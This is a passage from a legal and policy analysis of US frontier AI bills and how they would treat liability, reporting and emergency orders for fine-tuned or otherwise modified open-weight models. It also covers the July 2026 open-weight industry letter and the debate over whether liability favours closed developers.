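The June discussion draft put its binding requirements on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill's lowest tier has no revenue or spending minimum, so the dollar thresholds would not protect the small firm if a court adopted the broad reading of "frontier developer".

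The firm would then have to publish a report before or when it released its version. A hobbyist could write the report in an afternoon, since most of the contents are simple, such as a way to contact the firm, the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a firm worth $2 million could owe everything it had after two days. The official running the system could raise the computing threshold but could not add a revenue minimum to the lowest tier. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that counts only the computing an entity used itself.

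The thresholds may help the original developer in the invented case more. It spent $150 million training one model, so it would have to train seven such models in three years to reach $1 billion in AI spending through training alone. If it spent less than $1 billion, it would not need a risk plan. The bill requires each release report to include the risk assessments conducted under that plan, so a developer without a plan would have none to include. It could publish the weights without checking whether the model could attack a power grid and still comply with the Act.

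SB 1047 would have required that check. The smaller developers that the FRONTIER Act exempts probably have the least money to pay victims.

### When publishing weights requires a new report

The FRONTIER Act defines "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, although the term usually suggests a change to the model itself. The Act's examples include releasing weights and offering customers a new way to fine-tune the model.

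If a company sells access to a closed model and later publishes the weights, the Act would require a new report by the day of publication. Even if the weights have not changed, the company can no longer control how people use them. For a large developer, whose plan must include assessments of each model, publication is a sensible time to make it reconsider the danger. SB 53 has no equally specific provision.

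The definition is not fully consistent with the computing clause, which treats fine-tuning as a kind of substantial modification, because fine-tuning changes the model but not necessarily how people get it. The definition is also partly circular, because a change counts only if it makes an assessment necessary, and the developer must first judge whether it does. The bill gives the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to write clearer criteria.

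That official also has to set minimum requirements for large developers' risk plans. The bill doesn't mention testing a model after hostile fine-tuning. But it defines deployment to include making a model available for modification, and catastrophic risk to include risk from deployment. A regulation could therefore require such testing without a new act of Congress. Until one does, a large developer could argue that a plan covering only the finished model was enough.

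### Which harms count

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that the developer's own conduct, including deployment, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or giving help that isn't publicly available with a weapon, including a cyberweapon.

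Like SB 1047, the bill excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion would not help the original developer if the model chose the targets and wrote the attack code, even if another firm had removed the model's refusals. The case is harder if fine-tuning added the ability to attack. The base model would have contributed something, but the developer could argue that the model's contribution was not material.

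Another exclusion covers information publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't cite a rival's open-weight model as proof that the information was already available. SB 1047 had a similar rule, but only for rivals' models large enough for that bill to cover. Such a rule makes sense in a bill about planning ahead, since otherwise each company could excuse itself by citing the others' models. It doesn't change the but-for test in a negligence suit, where the rival's model still matters.

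### Reporting what strangers do

Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident involving "its frontier models" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The chamber's coalition had argued that developers could not feasibly report incidents in systems they didn't control.

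This objection is weaker than it sounds. The reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never hears about an attack has nothing to report, and one that reads about it in a newspaper can report it to the state. It is harder to decide whether a model still counts as the developer's after a stranger has fine-tuned it. California could settle that question without making the developer liable, since reporting an incident need not be an admission of fault.

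The FRONTIER Act sets a 72-hour deadline that starts once the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Incidents include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights. The drafters were probably thinking of thieves and intruders, but a literal reading could include people who break a license. If a developer's license bans deliberately removing safety measures, a fine-tuner who removes them has arguably made an unauthorized modification, while the same change would be authorized under an Apache license.

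A developer with the stricter license might then have to report every stripped version it learned about, and users have already put thousands of such versions of various models online. Its competitor with the Apache license would have nothing to report. A regulator could prevent this disparity by limiting the rule to weights the developer possesses.

### Emergency orders reach modified models

The FRONTIER Act deals directly with modified copies in its section on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

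Unless the order provided otherwise, it would apply to every model produced by changing the original's weights, including by fine-tuning, quantizing or merging them. It would also apply to models later trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs. This scope is broader than SB 1047's definition of a derivative, which did not mention distillation, and it sets no minimum cost.

The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. The small firm works independently, so it would not obviously be bound, even though the order covers its model. The original developer could not host or sell the firm's version, but the firm could probably leave the file online. A hub that kept distributing the base model for the developer after receiving the order would be at greater risk, because it would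 be helping the developer do something the order prohibits.

Suppose that in the invented case the government learned of the danger on day 30, when the stranger wrote to the developer, and issued an order the next day. The order could stop the developer from distributing the base model, but it would not remove the 3,000 copies of the firm's version already downloaded, and it might not stop new downloads from the firm's page. An order issued before publication would be much more useful.

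A person bound by an order could owe $10 million for each day of violation and face up to ten years in prison if the violation is deliberate. Such severe penalties are a good reason to define more clearly who is bound, especially for universities and small companies that might not know whether their work counts as participation.

### What victims could still do

Only the U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties for breaches of the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties. Failing to publish a report for 15 days could cost a developer $15 million, none of which would go to victims. The maximum under SB 1047 would have been the same for a first violation by a developer that spent $150 million on computing power to train its model.

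The bill creates one private claim, against verifiers, the organizations that would assess very large developers. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. People who were seriously injured, or the families of people who died, could sue only for willful misconduct and would need clear and convincing evidence. A retailer that lost money in a cyberattack could not sue a careless verifier. This could be a problem if a developer relied on a favorable assessment when it published its weights, because the assessment would help the developer at trial, but nobody could recover damages from the verifier for its mistake.

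The bill gives the developer no immunity. It leaves states free to enforce "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence. The July text of SB 53 also preserved existing rights and remedies. The victim of the hypothetical attack could therefore bring the same claim as before, but would have the same difficulty proving that another model wouldn't have been enough to carry it out.

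The victim might have better evidence, however. A large developer's published plan would show what it had promised to test, and a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act would show where it had departed from the plan. If the developer had promised to test its model with hostile fine-tuning and skipped that test, the victim would have a good argument that the developer had been careless.

California judges can also presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. The original developer would argue that SB 53 concerns disasters that cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused $600 million. That defense would fail if the damage had been $1.2 billion and the model had run the attack by itself. The victim would still have to show that the violation caused the loss, which would be hard because a late or incomplete report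 seldom causes a cyberattack.

### Room for state rules

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. Read literally, it would still allow a state to require a developer to test its own model with the refusals removed, or to make the developer liable for modified copies, but not to require it to publish the test results.

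A separate part of Obernolte and Trahan's broader package could close that gap. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the package's June draft would block state laws on how companies build models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban. Trahan's office said the ban would cover parts of SB 942, the California watermarking law that contains the license-revocation rule, though Saxena doesn't specify which parts. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said the bills could be combined for a December floor vote. Any bill that the House and Senate don't both pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

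The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules defines a developer much more broadly than the Act's own duties do. An "artificial intelligence developer" is anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, however little computing they use, unless they only deploy it. The small firm would qualify because it trained its version. So a state could not require fine-tuners to report dangerous incidents, an option that Williams and colleagues considered. On the narrower reading of "frontier developer", federal law would not require fine-tuners to report anything either.

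## Whether liability favors companies that keep models closed

Opponents of making original developers liable for modified copies often argue that it would hand the AI market to companies that never publish their weights. Publishing would become more expensive. Companies that sell access to a closed model can watch for abuse and close accounts, so their costs would rise less. Some developers would stop publishing, and the startups, universities and hospitals that download models today would have to buy from a few closed services.

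Andrew Ng and others made a large part of this argument against SB 1047 in 2024. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them being true.

### What liability adds to the cost of publishing

In the invented case above, publishing the weights adds $6 million of expected harm. Suppose selling access to the same model would add only $1.5 million, because the company catches most attackers. If each company paid for all the harm it added, liability would cost the company that publishes $4.5 million more than the one that sells access. The closed company could also pass its cost on to customers, while a developer that gives its weights away has nobody to charge for them, though it may earn money elsewhere.

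Under ordinary negligence law, the developer would probably pay much less than that, because on these figures a victim can show only a one-in-three chance that the release caused the attack. The developer would still face legal bills and the risk that a jury would get this wrong.

Closed developers are easier to sue in some ways. If someone does harm through the developer's own service, the company can't blame a fine-tuner, and it has records of what happened. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding uses of its Claude models that could have supported biological weapons development. A company that ignored such records would be in serious trouble in court. The 13 complaints filed in one week of October 2026 were against OpenAI, which also sells mostly closed models.

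The burdens on closed and open developers differ most when legislators write duties with a closed service in mind. Slater observes that many proposals assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. A closed developer could easily comply with a duty to shut down every copy of a model, but a developer of open weights could not. Legislators can fix this by redrafting, as California's did with SB 1047's shutdown rule and the state's age-check law for operating systems. Colorado made a similar change to its age-check bill.

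The choice of liability rule also affects whether developers publish their models. Suppose that publishing a model would bring its developer $1 million, cause $6 million of expected harm and be worth $10 million to other people. Under strict liability, if victims could always prove their claims, the developer would expect to lose $5 million by publishing. It would therefore keep the weights private, leaving society $5 million worse off. Under negligence, a court that counted the benefits to others would not find the release careless, so the developer would owe nothing and could publish.

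If the release were worth only $2 million to others, publishing the model would be careless under the same test, and liability would rightly push the developer toward a closed service. Courts might struggle to value the benefits, though. Lower prices are partly a transfer from the closed companies' shareholders to their customers. The clearer gain is the work that people could not have afforded to do at the old price.

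### Large companies and closed companies

The size thresholds in the frontier AI bills exempt small developers but cover larger ones, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which mostly sell closed models. It therefore seems unlikely that the bills were meant to protect these three companies.

The cost of complying with liability rules favors large developers over small ones, whether or not they publish their weights. Meta is large and publishes models, while many startups sell closed services. If testing a model against hostile fine-tuning costs $3 million, that is 2% of the cost of a $150 million model and 30% of the cost of a $10 million one. Negligence law does not exempt small developers, although courts can expect less testing of less dangerous models.

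The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) could favor rich developers in another way. It lets a blameless deployer leave the case if the developer can pay, but can hold the deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer can't. If a bank were choosing between open-weight models from a wealthy American company and a startup, its lawyers would therefore prefer the wealthy company's model, even if the startup's was safer.

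The bank would reach the same conclusion about a closed service run by a startup. This is an advantage for established companies, but they don't lose it by publishing weights.

### The open-weight letter of July 2026

In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed nearly as well as leading American models. Reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing such restrictions. It had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 by August 3.

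The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying "frontier-model prices for every task". They also said that relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology with a few providers. They conceded that the original developer cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

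The letter did not mention liability. This is weak evidence that liability was not its signers' main worry, since a possible ban was more urgent. They also wrote favorably of "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". A negligence suit fits that description better than most safety rules do, because it requires that somebody has suffered harm.

Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) notes that Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, signed too. In a response Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals, who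 are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He added that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but that this had never been his goal.

Amodei instead wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he worried that a model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

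Amodei's testing rule would apply equally to open and closed developers, but it would probably stop more open releases. A closed developer can rely on filters that run on its own machines, while a fair test of an open model has to assume that someone will remove its refusals. This reflects a real difference in risk, but the rule would still suit Anthropic, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* points out that all three of Amodei's proposals match the company's commercial position.

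The letter's supporters had commercial interests too. State of AI observes that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models than if they all bought from five providers.

| Company or group | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft | Signed and published the letter | Sells closed models and hosts open ones |
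| Palantir | Signed | Building custom open-weight models for US agencies with Nvidia |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed within days | Sell mostly closed models |
| Anthropic | Didn't sign, but opposed a ban | Sells closed models |
| Little Tech Association | Sent its own letter for 179 startups | Startups want cheap models, including foreign ones |

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 22, 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. They also backed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply, but OpenAI's did neither.

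Closed companies would probably lobby for more liability if they thought it would hurt their open rivals, but OpenAI backed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from claims over the largest disasters. Anthropic supported enforcement by the state in Massachusetts, and neither company has campaigned for victims' claims over modified copies. Liability could still favor closed companies over open developers, since a rule can help a company that never asked for it.

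The charge of regulatory capture is mostly made against safety rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who prefers existing liability law to new regulation, is among those who say that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

### Chinese developers

If American developers published fewer models, buyers would not necessarily turn to American closed services, because many already use Chinese open-weight models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a memo from the conservative Manhattan Institute, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. According to the memo, Alibaba's Qwen family has 151,448 derivatives on the site, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models.

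Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, is a rough measure of use. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of its tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. Those figures come from a study that OpenRouter did with Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the July letter. By April 2026, Chinese companies handled more than 45% of OpenRouter's weekly volume. OpenRouter's users are comparing models, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share among companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google. Download counts can also overstate use, because one person's automated system can download a model thousands of times.

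Chinese models are close enough in quality to compete. The memo cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the best open Chinese models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. That gap would matter little to a startup using a model for simple work such as sorting invoices.

If liability discouraged only American open releases, many startups would depend on Chinese developers instead of closed American ones. They would have to use closed American models mainly if the government also kept Chinese models out. American victims would also be worse off, because a judgment against a company with no assets in the United States is hard to collect.

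The AI LEAD Act would bar a foreign developer from deploying any product in the United States until it named an agent there, and the attorney general could ask for a court order to enforce the ban. But the agent would not have to pay a judgment against the developer, and a court order against a company in Hangzhou would not delete model weights already on American computers.

The Act's stand-in rule for deployers would have more effect. It would make Chinese models more expensive for legitimate businesses and American open models from solvent companies more attractive, but it would do nothing to stop the attacker in the invented case.

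### Federal policy since the 2024 review

The federal government's 2024 review advised monitoring open-weight models without restricting them. That advice is no longer current, and no single policy has replaced it, but most of the government's later restrictions have applied to chips and closed models.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that the rule did not control open weights. The Trump administration said that spring that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it on November 16, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The replacement restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in other countries' data centers.

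In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open weights (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)). Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October Washington had still not blacklisted Chinese open-weight companies over distillation and was relying on narrower measures, including bans on government purchases.

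The harshest order went to a closed developer, Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its newest models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The shutdown is the best recent evidence for the last step of the entrenchment argument, that depending on closed services is risky for buyers. Customers running downloaded weights could have kept using them. But an export order caused the shutdown, not liability.

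### Whether fear of liability has kept any model closed

There is no good public evidence that fear of liability for modified copies led any developer to withhold, delay or move a release. That doesn't show it never happened, since companies seldom explain why they didn't publish a model and they keep their lawyers' advice confidential.

The better-known cases of developers delaying or withholding models have explanations other than liability. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety reasons. Meta withheld its multimodal models from the European Union in 2024 because of a dispute about European regulation. The Manhattan Institute memo says leading American developers keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

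If a developer published an older model that was weaker than several Chinese models already available, an attacker would gain almost nothing, and a victim would find it very hard to prove that the release made the difference. The legal risk would be very small, yet developers keep such models closed, which suggests that concerns about distillation or commercial motives matter more than liability. A cautious legal department might still object, since a lawsuit is expensive even when the company wins.

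Better data could settle whether liability favors companies that keep models closed. Researchers would need a list of models that developers considered publishing, with the planned and actual release dates, safety test results and the reasons given internally for each decision. They could then compare decisions before and after a new liability law, for models above and below its size threshold.

Suppose that developers published 12 of 20 large models in the year before a liability law and 6 of 20 in the year after, while publishing 30 of 50 small models in both years. It would be reasonable to suspect that the law caused the drop, but with so few large models, a change of that size would happen by chance about one time in ten. The law might also have caused the drop by persuading developers to take real dangers seriously. To separate that from fear of lawsuits, researchers would have to check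 whether developers had also withheld models that stayed safe in hostile fine-tuning tests.

Insurance would be easier to study. If insurers quoted a much higher price for the same model when its developer planned to publish the weights, and the gap was larger in California than in Texas, that would show the cost of the legal risk. Companies could also be moving their releases abroad. Signs of this would include American companies publishing through foreign subsidiaries or blocking downloads from particular states.

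### Exempting open releases, or paying for them

Legislators worried about entrenchment could exempt open-weight developers from liability, but that would also favor one business model. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One sells access, and the other publishes the weights because it makes money from chips or cloud computing. If only the first can be sued, the second company's victims must bear losses that the first company would have to cover. The first company could also avoid liability for its next model by publishing the weights, and would have the most reason to do so if the model was dangerous. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy calls publication a separate business decision and argues that a developer's duties should be the same either way.

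An exemption limited to non-commercial projects, such as university research, would avoid most of this problem. Slater mentions the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and has lighter rules for some organizations that support free software.

Another option is to reward companies for publishing models while leaving victims' rights unchanged. Leading American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. In their Manhattan Institute memo, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting it only to companies that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. They admit that few models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and still no threat to the companies'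 intellectual property.

An earlier proposal by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would require large developers to release small "analog" versions of their biggest closed models so that outsiders could study them. The researchers work at Martian, an AI startup that could use such models itself. The smaller models should usually be less dangerous, which would also reduce the developer's legal risk.

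The Manhattan Institute's trade depends on how much developers value antitrust protection. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety cooperation. If he is right, a narrow exemption gives developers little reason to give away models. An exemption that let them coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases would be worth much more to them, but it would also harm competition more.

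The trade would not remove the original developer's legal risk. If someone modified a model released under the pact and used it in an attack, the developer might argue that the agreement had required it to publish, but a court would probably answer that it had joined voluntarily. The independent evaluation would help the developer more, if the evaluators had tested the model with its refusals removed. A developer worried about these claims would probably ask for protection from them as part of the bargain. If Congress agreed, victims would bear losses that they might otherwise have recovered from the developer.
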